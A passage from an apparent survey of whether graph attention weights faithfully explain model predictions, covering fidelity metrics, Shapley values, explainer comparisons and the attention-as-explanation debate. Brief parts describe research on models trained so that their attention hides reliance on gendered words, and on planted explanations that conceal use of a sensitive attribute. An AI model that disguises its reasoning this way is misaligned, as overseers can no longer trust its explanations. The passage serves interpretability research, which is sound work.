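$$\mathrm{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - \exp\left(-\mathrm{KL}\left(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S)\right)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different, so the score rises from 0 towards 1. In multi-agent control, Kailas and colleagues compute the score at every timestep and average it over timesteps and episodes.

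The score depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution centred on the output, with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping only B moves the centre from 2 to 1, which gives a divergence of 0.5 and an unfaithfulness of 0.39. With a standard deviation of 2, the same shift gives an unfaithfulness of 0.12. A less confident model can therefore seem to have more faithful explanations, even if its forecasts move just as far.

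Unfaithfulness also measures only sufficiency, so an explanation that lists every neighbour gets a perfect score of 0. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) defines faithfulness more broadly, to cover perturbed copies of a node as well as the node itself.

### Shapley values

Removing one agent measures its effect when all the others are present. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding the agent over every subset $S$ of the others:

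$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F(S \cup \{j\}) - F(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ agents. The fraction is the share of orderings of $N$ in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before $j$, so the Shapley value is the average change in output when $j$ is added, taken over all orderings.

In the example, the output is 2 with only A, 1 with only B and 5 with only C. It is 1.67 with A and B, 2.43 with A and C, and 2 with B and C. If we set the output for an empty scene to 0, the Shapley values are 0.35 for A, −0.37 for B and 2.02 for C, which add up to 2, the output with all three agents. A ranks first by attention, B by single removal and C by Shapley value.

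Most of C's Shapley value comes from the orders in which C is added first and raises the output from 0 to 5. These orders contribute 1.67 of the 2.02, so the result depends heavily on the value we chose for the empty scene. If we set that value to 2, the Shapley values of A, B and C become −0.32, −1.03 and 1.35. If we set it to 4, B's value is the largest in magnitude. We have to choose a value because softmax over no neighbours is undefined. In a GAT with self-loops, a natural choice is the output with only the target present.

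An alternative is to replace an agent instead of deleting it. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a credit-scoring procedure that computes Shapley values by swapping an applicant's details for those of an approved reference applicant. In traffic, the equivalent might be to replace a moving car with a parked one, which would measure the effect of the car's motion rather than its presence.

Shapley values handle redundancy better than single removal. When either of two pedestrians is enough to make the model predict braking, single removal gives both of them a score of 0. Each has a Shapley value of one half, because the pedestrian added first changes the prediction, and each is added first in half of the possible orders. However, the number of subsets grows quickly, from 8 for three neighbours to more than a million for twenty. With many agents, researchers have to sample subsets or approximate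 the values in some other way.

### The explainers used for comparison

Papers that test attention usually compare it with other ways of producing an edge attribution. Four of them recur in this literature.

*Attention Explainer* uses the network's own attention weights as the explanation, so it needs no optimisation.

*GNNExplainer* learns a mask with a number $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each edge, and can learn a mask for features as well. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced it as a method that needs no retraining and no change to the network. In common implementations, gradient descent minimises

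$$\mathrm{CE}(Y, F(G_S(\Omega))) + \alpha\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the original prediction $Y$ and the output on the masked graph. The other terms favour small masks and push their entries towards 0 or 1 (here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed settings, not attention weights).

*GraphMask* searches for a subgraph with as few edges as possible that keeps the model's output within a set distance of the original. Its binary mask either includes an edge in the explanation or excludes it.

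*Integrated gradients* moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x-x'))}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. In the three-agent example, if we keep the attention weights fixed and let the messages grow from 0, the attributions equal the weighted messages, which are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

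He and Mishne prove that in a one-layer linear network that sums its messages, integrated gradients and occlusion give identical attributions, and GNNExplainer's objective reduces to keeping the edges with positive gradients. Integrated gradients and occlusion no longer match in a GAT because of the softmax rescaling, so integrated gradients gives A an attribution of 1.2 although A's removal effect is 0.

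The result about GNNExplainer affects comparisons with attention. He and Mishne use it to explain an earlier finding that GNNExplainer fails to distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant evidence. Suppose a model predicts that a car will go straight on, and one neighbour makes this less likely. GNNExplainer would tend to mask out that neighbour, even though the neighbour influences the forecast. If attention gave the neighbour a large weight, the two methods would disagree, and attention would reflect its influence more accurately.

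### Inputs unlike the training data

A large change in output after a deletion might mean that the model relied on what was deleted, or that it behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation is a chemical group with only two edges. Computing negative fidelity means feeding just those two edges to a network trained on whole molecules, so the output may not be meaningful.

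Deleting an agent can give the model an unusual input, depending on how the test does it. Removing a parked van from a traffic scene leaves an ordinary scene, but setting the van's features to zero may place a stationary object at the coordinate origin, which could be where the target is. In Kailas and colleagues' experiments, every agent communicates with every other at all times, so deleting any edge creates a graph unlike the ones the policy normally receives.

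Zheng and colleagues proposed to delete less. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. Their robust fidelities are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G - E_{\alpha_1}(G_S))\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - G_S))\right]$$

where $P(y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to the label. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ recovers the ordinary versions. In their main experiment they used 0.1 and 0.9, so the positive test deletes about a tenth of the explanation and the negative test keeps about nine tenths of everything else.

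They tested the metrics on four datasets in which a known pattern, or motif, determines the label. They damaged the motif by deleting some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, then checked whether each metric's score worsened as the damage grew. A perfect positive fidelity metric would have a correlation of −1 with the amount of damage. For a graph convolutional network, which has no attention, ordinary positive fidelity had correlations of 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19 on the four datasets. The robust version had correlations between −0.99 and −1.00 on all of them.

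This is a large improvement, but the check is valid only if the network relies on the motif. For a second type of network on the Tree-Grid dataset, both versions had a correlation of +1.00, so more damaged explanations scored better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network generalised poorly on this task. If so, it may not have used the motif, and the motif's poor scores may have been correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by the correct answer applies here too.

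Robust fidelity is also less informative when a target has only a few neighbours. If the explanation is A and B, then with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ the test deletes neither in 81% of samples and both in only 1%. The average shift is 0.07, compared with 3 for ordinary positive fidelity. Deleting so few agents keeps the input similar to the training data, but the test can miss agents whose influence shows only when both are deleted.

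Retraining is another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs. *GInX-Eval* removes the parts an explanation marks as important, then fine-tunes the network on what remains. Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, compared masking with retraining for networks on graphs with several types of node. On IMDB, a film dataset, keeping only the top-ranked nodes made one network clearly less accurate, but a network retrained on those nodes recovered most of the lost accuracy and sometimes outperformed the original. The nodes evidently contained more useful information than the masking test had indicated. However, retraining produces a different network, so we can't use its accuracy to determine which nodes the original relied on.

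### Explanations with too much in them

Adding agents to an explanation usually makes it more sufficient, and an explanation that contains every agent is perfectly sufficient. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't fix this. Azzolin and colleagues proved that positive fidelity often doesn't penalize irrelevant additions either. If only one edge affects the prediction, deleting an explanation that contains it has the same effect whether the explanation has zero or fifty irrelevant edges. The robust version has the same flaw, because it deletes the important edge with probability $\alpha_1$ regardless of how many other edges the explanation contains.

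They correct this by deleting a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. Deleting one edge always removes the important edge if the explanation contains only that edge, but does so only a quarter of the time if it also contains three irrelevant ones. They tested this on GSAT, a network that produces its own explanations. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust positive fidelity rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the corrected score fell from 54 to 34.

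They also proved that, for some models and graphs, two choices of perturbation can give a single explanation scores at opposite ends of the scale. Their experimental evidence for this is weaker. Changing the perturbation swapped the top two of three networks, but the gaps between those two were within the variation across five training runs.

They also give a reason to doubt that perfect faithfulness is a sensible aim. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. If a network is injective, meaning that different neighbourhoods always produce different outputs, the only strictly faithful explanation for a target is everything within reach of the network's layers. For one layer, this is a list of all the neighbours, which is no use to an engineer. GATs aren't generally injective (the example layer outputs 2 with or without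 A), but every neighbour has a positive weight, so most will have at least a tiny effect. A useful explanation therefore has to leave out influences below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure in networks designed to explain themselves. These networks can predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they compute labels, and most faithfulness metrics can miss this. Such explanations sometimes arise naturally, and an attacker can also plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. The paper proposes a metric that detects both kinds.

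### Soft masks and hard cut-offs

Attention weights and GNNExplainer's masks give each edge a continuous score, but measuring fidelity requires choosing what to delete. A hard cut-off keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges and deletes the rest. A soft mask multiplies each edge by its score, and its complement multiplies each edge by one minus the score.

If we use the attention weights as a soft mask on the weighted messages, without rescaling, the example's output is 0.86 under the explanation and 1.14 under its complement. Negative fidelity is 1.14, positive fidelity is 0.86 and delta fidelity is −0.28, which would count against attention. With a hard cut-off at two agents, delta fidelity was 2.67. Soft masks are particularly unfavourable to attention because the weights sum to one. If twenty neighbours have equal weights, the mask removes 95% of every message. A network that concentrates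 its attention on one neighbour avoids this loss, so its score can improve even if its ranking of neighbours doesn't.

The mismatch also affects explainers that learn soft masks. Jiang and Ding tested GNNExplainer with a hard cut-off on DBLP, a dataset of publications. On HAN, a network with attention between neighbours, GNNExplainer's sufficiency score was 95.6 out of 100, compared with 78.4 for a random mask of the same kind. When they replaced the attention between neighbours with a fixed average, GNNExplainer's score fell to 71.6 and the random mask's rose to 93.2. They attribute the poor result to the gap between the soft mask that GNNExplainer optimises and the hard mask they tested.

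### Random baselines and borrowed judges

Sufficiency scores should be compared with a random baseline, because almost any explanation is sufficient when a few edges hardly affect the prediction. In one case, the sufficiency score was 71.6, but a random mask scored 93.2. He and Mishne cite an earlier comparison in which existing explainers struggled to beat randomly chosen edges on some datasets. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that produce their own explanations. According to Azzolin and colleagues, it showed that these networks seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to those explanations. The random baseline should contain as many agents as the explanation does. With three neighbours, a random guess will be right about the most influential one a third of the time.

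Some studies compare attention with another explainer instead of using deletion. Jiang and Ding did this for attention over meta-paths, which are types of connection such as two authors sharing a paper. Across 100 training runs on DBLP, they correlated the attention on each meta-path with its gradient-based importance. The rank correlation was 0.07 for HAN and 0.79 for the version without attention between neighbours. They note that this "measures consistency, not necessarily correctness". A low correlation might mean that attention, the gradients or both are misleading. Carrasco and colleagues' comparison of attention with integrated gradients has the same weakness. Agreement is a little more informative when the methods make different assumptions, but they can still be wrong in the same way.

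### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements aren't mainly measurement errors. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of numbers isn't a claim until someone interprets it. Attention weights could be read as predictions of how much the output changes when each agent is removed, as a ranking of agents, or as a way to select a few agents, and each reading needs a different test.

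The natural way to test whether an agent's presence changed the forecast is to remove the whole agent, let the model recompute its weights, and measure the shift in the predicted position. Negative fidelity, with a limit on how many agents the explanation may contain, tests whether a few agents are enough to produce the forecast. Shapley values suit claims about each agent's share of the output, especially when agents are redundant. These tests don't measure how the forecast would respond if a pedestrian took one step to the left, which requires moving her in the input or computing a gradient.

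Researchers can measure influence on accuracy by applying the same deletions and Shapley formula to the prediction error, as Jost and colleagues did. Fidelity scores based on the true label's probability come close to measuring this kind of influence, even when papers present them as tests of what the model relied on.

These tests change only the model's input, so they cannot show whether one agent influenced another in the world. To test that, researchers need scenes in which they already know who affected whom, such as simulations with programmed interactions.

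## Experiments that change the attention and keep the prediction

A researcher can also leave the input alone and change the attention weights inside the model. If very different weights give nearly the same prediction, the original weights don't seem to explain it. Natural language processing researchers argued about this in 2019, and writers on graph attention still refer to their dispute.

### The case against attention in language models

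*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of them had a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer then takes a weighted sum of the vectors, much as a graph layer does with messages.

They first compared each word's attention weight with the gradient of the output for that word, and with the change in output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and removal effects. On newsgroup posts, both averages were around 0.1. On every dataset but one, gradients and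 removal effects agreed more with each other than with attention.

Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. In many texts the prediction barely changed, even when a single word had started with a large share of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69, and for many texts they found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, because changing the weights changed the positive predictions. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words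 in those records reveal the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights to zero and rescaled the rest, which is equivalent to removing a neighbour from a single graph layer. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in models that attend to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of documents kept the same predicted class after either removal.

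Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the class changed. Removing the items with the largest attention weights first often took more removals than ordering them by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In the three-agent example, the gradient with respect to a neighbour's weight is the neighbour's message, which suggests that the gradient order does better because it uses information that the weight lacks. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

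*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) showed that a model can rely on words that get almost no attention weight. The researchers trained models to predict a person's occupation while penalising attention to gendered words. In one model, the weight on those words fell from about half to less than 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model without access to the words reached 93.3%, so the penalised model was evidently still using them. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, but the result means that a model can be accurate even if its attention weights don't show which words it uses.

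### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer could produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words and the model predicts one number, so many sets of weights can give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

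Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests, including training the model with equal attention weights. On two news tasks, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so they excluded those tasks as useless for the debate. One was the newsgroup task, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights improved the model's predictions there.

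Another test was to train eight copies of each model from different random seeds, to see how much the attention weights vary when no one tries to change them. On short film-review sentences the weights were surprisingly stable. On the negative diabetes cases they varied widely between copies, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less impressive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original's predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model's weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.62, and its F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. So a trained layer can produce very different weights without losing accuracy, although they found that this is much harder than it had appeared from the search on individual texts.

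Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the original and adversarial weights to a simpler model that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could put weight on the useful words and still base its prediction on others. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the adversarial models should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction.

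The correlation and removal results still hold after this exchange, at least for recurrent models. Only part of the argument from alternative weights still holds, and the three-agent example shows which part.

### Other weights with the same output

In that example, A, B and C have messages 2, 1 and 5 and weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is 2. Weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 also give 2. So does every set of the form

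$$(\alpha_A, \alpha_B, \alpha_C) = (1-4c,\ 3c,\ c), \qquad 0 \le c \le 0.25$$

Agent A can therefore have all the weight, none of it or anything in between. (Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1 here, but it can come as close as we like.)

We learn little about the original layer from most of these alternatives. A layer with the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, would give the same output in this scene, but if B left, its output would rise to 3.5, while the original layer's would rise to 2.43. The two layers compute different functions that happen to agree on this input. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right about such cases. The second set of weights isn't a rival explanation of the original layer, because that layer never used it.

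The weights 0, 0.75 and 0.25 are different because the original layer produces them when A leaves the scene and it rescales the remaining weights. The unchanged output is therefore direct evidence that A's presence made no difference, despite its weight of 0.6. An alternative set of weights counts against the original when the model would produce it for a relevant change in the scene. Serrano and Smith's removals nearly meet this condition, but most weights found by a free search don't.

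Shuffling the weights changes the output only a little when the messages involved are similar. If A and B exchange weights, the output moves from 2 to 1.7, but if A and C exchange weights, it moves to 3.5. A shuffle can therefore show that the weights hardly matter in a given scene, but not whether they rank the agents correctly.

Similar weights can also accompany different outputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal and cautions that it doesn't directly indicate what information a model uses.

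### From words to agents

An agent graph usually has fewer weights per target than a long text, so different weights are less likely to give the same prediction. Suppose a target has $n$ weights, including its own, and the rest of the model uses $m$ independent coordinates of the summed message. To keep the output the same, alternative weights must satisfy $m+1$ equations, one for each coordinate and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. If $n$ is greater than $m+1$, other weights with exactly the same output always exist. This is the case for a film review with 179 weights and a model that uses one coordinate, which gives only two equations. A car with four neighbours has five weights, so if the decoder uses four or more coordinates, the original weights will usually be the only exact solution.

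Different attention weights can still give nearly the same prediction. Two pedestrians who walk side by side probably send similar messages, so attention can shift from one to the other with little effect on the forecast. When a model has several attention heads, a change in one can also offset a change in another. And a policy that only chooses between braking and driving on resembles a text classifier, because many different weighted sums lead to the same choice. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted a similar contrast in language, where shuffling the weights disturbed question answering, the task with the most open-ended output, more than the other tasks.

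How well attention weights indicate importance also depends on how the model encodes its inputs. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews and reached 0.81 on one hospital task. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Many trajectory models encode each agent's history separately before the first graph layer, so their first-layer weights resemble these favourable cases more than the recurrent ones.

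However, separate encoding doesn't guarantee separate information. If a cyclist has already swerved around a pedestrian, the cyclist's recorded path contains information about the pedestrian before any message passes between them. Pruthi and colleagues measured how much this can matter in models that identify a person's gender from text. They trained the models to hide their use of pronouns, then set the attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent model was still right more than 99% of the time, because the information had already spread to other words. The accuracy of the model with separate encoding fell to about 50%. In a graph network with two layers, an agent with a negligible weight could likewise affect the forecast through a neighbour it shares with the target.

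### Tests on graph networks

The comparison with equal weights is the easiest of these tests to apply to graphs. Veličković and colleagues in effect ran it on proteins, where learned weights did better than equal ones. But *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) found that the weights a GAT learns are almost equal for most nodes, especially those with few neighbours. For these nodes, the ranking depends on tiny differences, and swapping the weights would change very little.

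*Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures* (2023), which concerns automotive applications, cites earlier work on attention used to pool nodes. That attention had a negligible effect under typical conditions, and performance depended heavily on how its parameters were initialised. Attention may matter more for agents in traffic, since learned attention clearly beat fixed weights in SCOUT.

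*Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (2023) ranks types of object by their attention in a trained graph network that aligns 3D scans. It then sets the last-layer weights of the highest-ranked types to zero and compares attention with the change in accuracy. Shin and colleagues object to masking weights after the softmax, because the remaining weights no longer sum to one, which never happens in normal use. They set the score to zero before the softmax instead. This lowers the weight of the cyclist in the first worked example, which has a score of 2, from 0.67 to 0.21. This change reduces the edge's effect without removing it, and it would raise the weight of any edge with a negative score.

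Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, give some of the more encouraging evidence. Their network recognises places in a simulated office from the types of object nearby, using two message-passing layers followed by a GATv2 layer. They removed all objects of one type at a time and ranked six types twice, once by the loss of accuracy and once by how far the attention weights shifted, adjusting for how common each type was. The attention ranking was the same in all three runs. In the first run, its rank correlation with the accuracy ranking works out at 0.71. Integrated gradients scored best on a combined test of necessity and sufficiency, and attention came second when the explanation had to be small.

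The network's accuracy also depended partly on its attention layer. Removing the layer cut the main accuracy measure from 0.72 to 0.09, but replacing it with a third message-passing layer gave 0.61. These rankings describe types of object across a whole building, though, and a network could get them right while misranking the neighbours of a particular target. The three runs also seem to differ in the environment rather than the training seed, so they don't show whether retraining would change the ranking.

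Magister and Liò responded to the dispute by giving their graph layer a single head and static attention, which they consider easier to interpret. Even if they are right, the weights are no more faithful, because a neighbour's effect still depends on its message as well as its weight.

### Stable attention and faithful attention

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, start from a different weakness. Adding a few edges and nodes to a graph can change both a GAT's predictions and the neighbours with the largest weights. They argue that such unstable weights can't be a faithful explanation, and propose a modified form of attention called Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI). (Hu and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2025.) If $w$ is the original set of weights and $\tilde{w}$ the new one, FGAI must have four properties:

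- The $k$ neighbours with the largest weights are mostly the same under $\tilde{w}$ as under $w$.
- Those top $k$ neighbours stay mostly the same when $\tilde{w}$ changes by a limited amount.
- The predictions under $\tilde{w}$ are close to those under $w$.
- The predictions stay close when $\tilde{w}$ changes by a limited amount.

Training combines the four in one objective:

$$\min_{\tilde{w}}\; D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 L(w,\tilde{w}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R} D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(\tilde{w}+\delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\lVert\rho\rVert\le R} L(\tilde{w},\tilde{w}+\rho)$$

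Here $D$ measures the distance between two predictions, and $L$ is a differentiable penalty for having different top neighbours. The two maximisations search for the most damaging change to the weights within a radius $R$, and training then reduces the damage.

FGAI makes networks much more robust. On a graph of Amazon products, adding edges and nodes lowered a GAT's F1 from 0.82 to 0.24, while FGAI's stayed at about 0.86. FGAI's attention weights changed only about a fifth as much as the GAT's. With GATv2 on the same graph, however, adversarial training, a standard defence against such attacks, had a higher F1 than FGAI both before and after the change.

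Hu and colleagues evaluated the explanations with two metrics based on deleting edges. They deleted between 0% and 50% of the edges in steps of 10%, recorded how many correctly classified nodes remained correct, and fitted a straight line to the results. The metrics are the slopes of this line when the edges with the largest weights are deleted first and when those with the smallest are deleted first. Accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. All the methods behaved this way on the original graphs. On the attacked graphs, FGAI still did, but accuracy for GAT and GATv2 rose as the edges with the smallest weights were deleted. Those edges had evidently been causing errors, so they had more influence than their weights suggested.

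These metrics have a flaw, because Hu and colleagues appear to rank edges across the whole graph. The edges with the largest weights tend to belong to nodes with few neighbours, so deleting those edges first leaves such nodes with almost no neighbours. This could lower accuracy quickly even if attention ranked each node's own neighbours at random.

The larger problem is that stability and faithfulness are different properties. Equal weights are very stable, but they don't distinguish one neighbour from another. FGAI also uses the original attention to judge which neighbours matter, so in the three-agent example it would have to keep A near the top even though removing A has no effect. The French electricity model showed the same problem in practice, since its attention rankings were stable but the measured effects were not.

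A faithful explanation should also be somewhat unstable. When the attack lowered the GAT's F1 to 0.24, the network was clearly computing something different, and an unchanged explanation would have hidden this. In traffic, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may be a small change in the input, but her attention weight should be able to rise sharply if the forecast now depends on her.

Hu and colleagues also claim that if the predictions under $\tilde{w}$ and $w$ are identical, the weights must be identical too. The alternative weights for A, B and C are a counterexample. Their fourth property is even harder to reconcile with explanation. Jain and Wallace treated predictions that stayed the same when the weights changed as evidence against attention, whereas FGAI trains the network to keep its predictions the same, and Hu and colleagues want the radius to be as large as possible. If the radius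 were unlimited and the prediction were not allowed to change, the attention weights would have no effect on the output.

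## Edge-perturbation tests on benchmark graphs

Papers that use a graph network's attention as an explanation usually average each edge's weights over the layers. Shin and colleagues argue that averaging makes attention look less faithful than it is. They proposed a correction called GATT and compared it with the average by altering one edge at a time and measuring how the prediction changed.

### Why averaging over layers misleads

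Suppose a car shares an edge with a cyclist, and the cyclist shares an edge with a pedestrian, but the pedestrian and the car share no edge. In a two-layer network, the pedestrian's information reaches the car through the cyclist, so the edge from the pedestrian to the cyclist affects the car's forecast only through its first-layer weight. Its second-layer weight changes the cyclist's final vector, which the car's forecast doesn't use, but averaging the edge's weights over layers still includes it. The average also leaves out the weight that the car gives the cyclist, although that weight limits how much of the pedestrian's information reaches the car.

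An averaged score is also the same for every target, so an edge far from a given target can outrank every edge that ends at it.

GATT counts a weight only where it can reach the target, and multiplies it by the later weights on its route. Write $\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$ for the weight that node $i$ gives neighbour $j$ in layer $m$. For a target $v$ in a network with $L$ layers, the attribution of the edge from $j$ to $i$ is

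$$\phi^{v}_{j\to i}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}P^{(m)}_{vi}\,\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$$

$P^{(m)}_{vi}$ is the sum, over every path from $i$ to $v$ through layers $m+1$ to $L$, of the product of the weights along that path. No layers remain after layer $L$, so $P^{(L)}_{vi}$ is 1 if $i$ is the target and 0 otherwise.

In the infection graph that Shin and colleagues traced, one edge into the target had a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the target's second-layer self-loop also had a weight of 0.25. GATT gives this edge a score of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, while averaging its weights across the two layers gives 0.575. A hypothetical edge that ends at the neighbour instead, with a weight of 0.9 in both layers, would average 0.9 and rank ahead of the edge into the target, but its GATT score would be only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

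In a one-layer network, GATT is the attention weight, so it would still rank A first in the three-agent example, even though removing A has no effect. The correction accounts for the routes information takes through the layers, but not for what the messages contain.

### Results for GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues picked 100 random targets in each of seven graphs, four of papers linked by citations and three of university web pages linked by hyperlinks. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the edge's attention score to zero. They recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell and whether the predicted class changed.

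They compared the attributions with the fall in probability by Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. For changed predictions they used the AUROC, the chance that an edge that changes the prediction has a higher attribution than an edge that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for two-layer networks on Cora:

| Network | Attribution | Correlation with fall in probability | AUROC for changed predictions |
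|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | GATT | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| GAT | Layer average | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| GATv2 | GATT | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| GATv2 | Layer average | 0.01 | 0.62 |

GATT clearly beats the average, but its correlation is high only for the original GAT. Across the seven graphs, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for two-layer GATs and from 0.05 to 0.27 for two-layer GATv2s. On Cora, GATv2 was at least as accurate a classifier as GAT (82.9% versus 82.0%).

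Rank correlations are more relevant to a claim about which neighbour matters most, and some are much lower than the Pearson correlations. On Arxiv, the largest citation graph, GATT had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 for the two-layer GAT but a Spearman correlation of 0.26. A few edges with large attributions and large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order of the others is nearly random. For GATv2, the Spearman correlation was 0.12 on Cora, 0.00 on Arxiv and −0.03 on Pubmed, another citation graph.

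Distance from the target could explain why GATT identifies the edges that change a GATv2's prediction so well but orders the edges so badly. Suppose 40 edges can affect a target, 4 of them end at it, and one of those 4 changes the prediction. Ranking the 4 nearest edges first, in random order, would give an expected AUROC of 0.96, the same as GATT's for GATv2 on Cora. GATT tends to favour near edges because they appear more often in the calculation and their weights go through fewer multiplications. Measuring how much the attention weights add would require comparing GATT with a ranking by distance alone, but Shin and colleagues compared it only with the layer average and random attributions.

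The AUROC figures may also depend on very few edges. Random attributions should score close to 0.5 if many edges change the prediction, but on Pubmed they scored 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2. A score that low is unlikely unless only a handful of edges changed any prediction.

Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" when people use the weights properly. Their results support this for the GAT, at least on this test. For GATv2, GATT could help someone shortlist edges that might change the predicted class, but not rank them by effect. Shin and colleagues consider changed predictions the most important measure in practice. That may be right for classifying papers, but a trajectory model predicts positions, which have no class to change. For such a model, the more relevant measure is how well GATT scores correlate with the size of the effect, and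 this correlation is weak for GATv2.

They think GATv2 does worse than the original GAT because the original's static attention makes its weights more predictable. They may be right, but the two networks differ in their whole scoring function, so the comparison can't isolate this cause. If they are right, this is a problem for agent models, because the restriction that makes the weights easier to interpret also forces the model to rank the same pedestrian first for two cars at opposite ends of a street.

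To separate the two parts of the correction, Shin and colleagues also tested a simpler score that adds up an edge's weights wherever the edge can reach the target, without multiplying them by later weights. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, this score had a correlation of 0.77, against 0.85 for GATT and 0.18 for the average, so most of the improvement came from counting only the weights that could affect the target. The multiplication mattered more in deeper networks. For a three-layer GAT on Pubmed, the simpler score had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.85 for GATT.

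The main experiments used a single attention head, but agent models often have several. When Shin and colleagues averaged the heads and then applied GATT, the correlation for a two-layer GAT on Cora stayed at 0.85 with eight heads. For a three-layer GAT on Pubmed, it fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

### What setting a score to zero does

Shin and colleagues set attention scores to zero instead of deleting edges because they worried that deletion would give the network unfamiliar inputs. This seems a minor concern for a single edge in a citation graph, since a paper with one fewer citation is still an ordinary paper. Setting scores to zero has a more serious problem, because zero has no special meaning for an attention score.

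Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the first worked example, the car, cyclist and van had scores of 1, 2 and 0. Adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but it changes the result of the test:

| Scores (car, cyclist, van) | Cyclist's weight before | Cyclist's weight after setting its score to zero |
|---|---|---|
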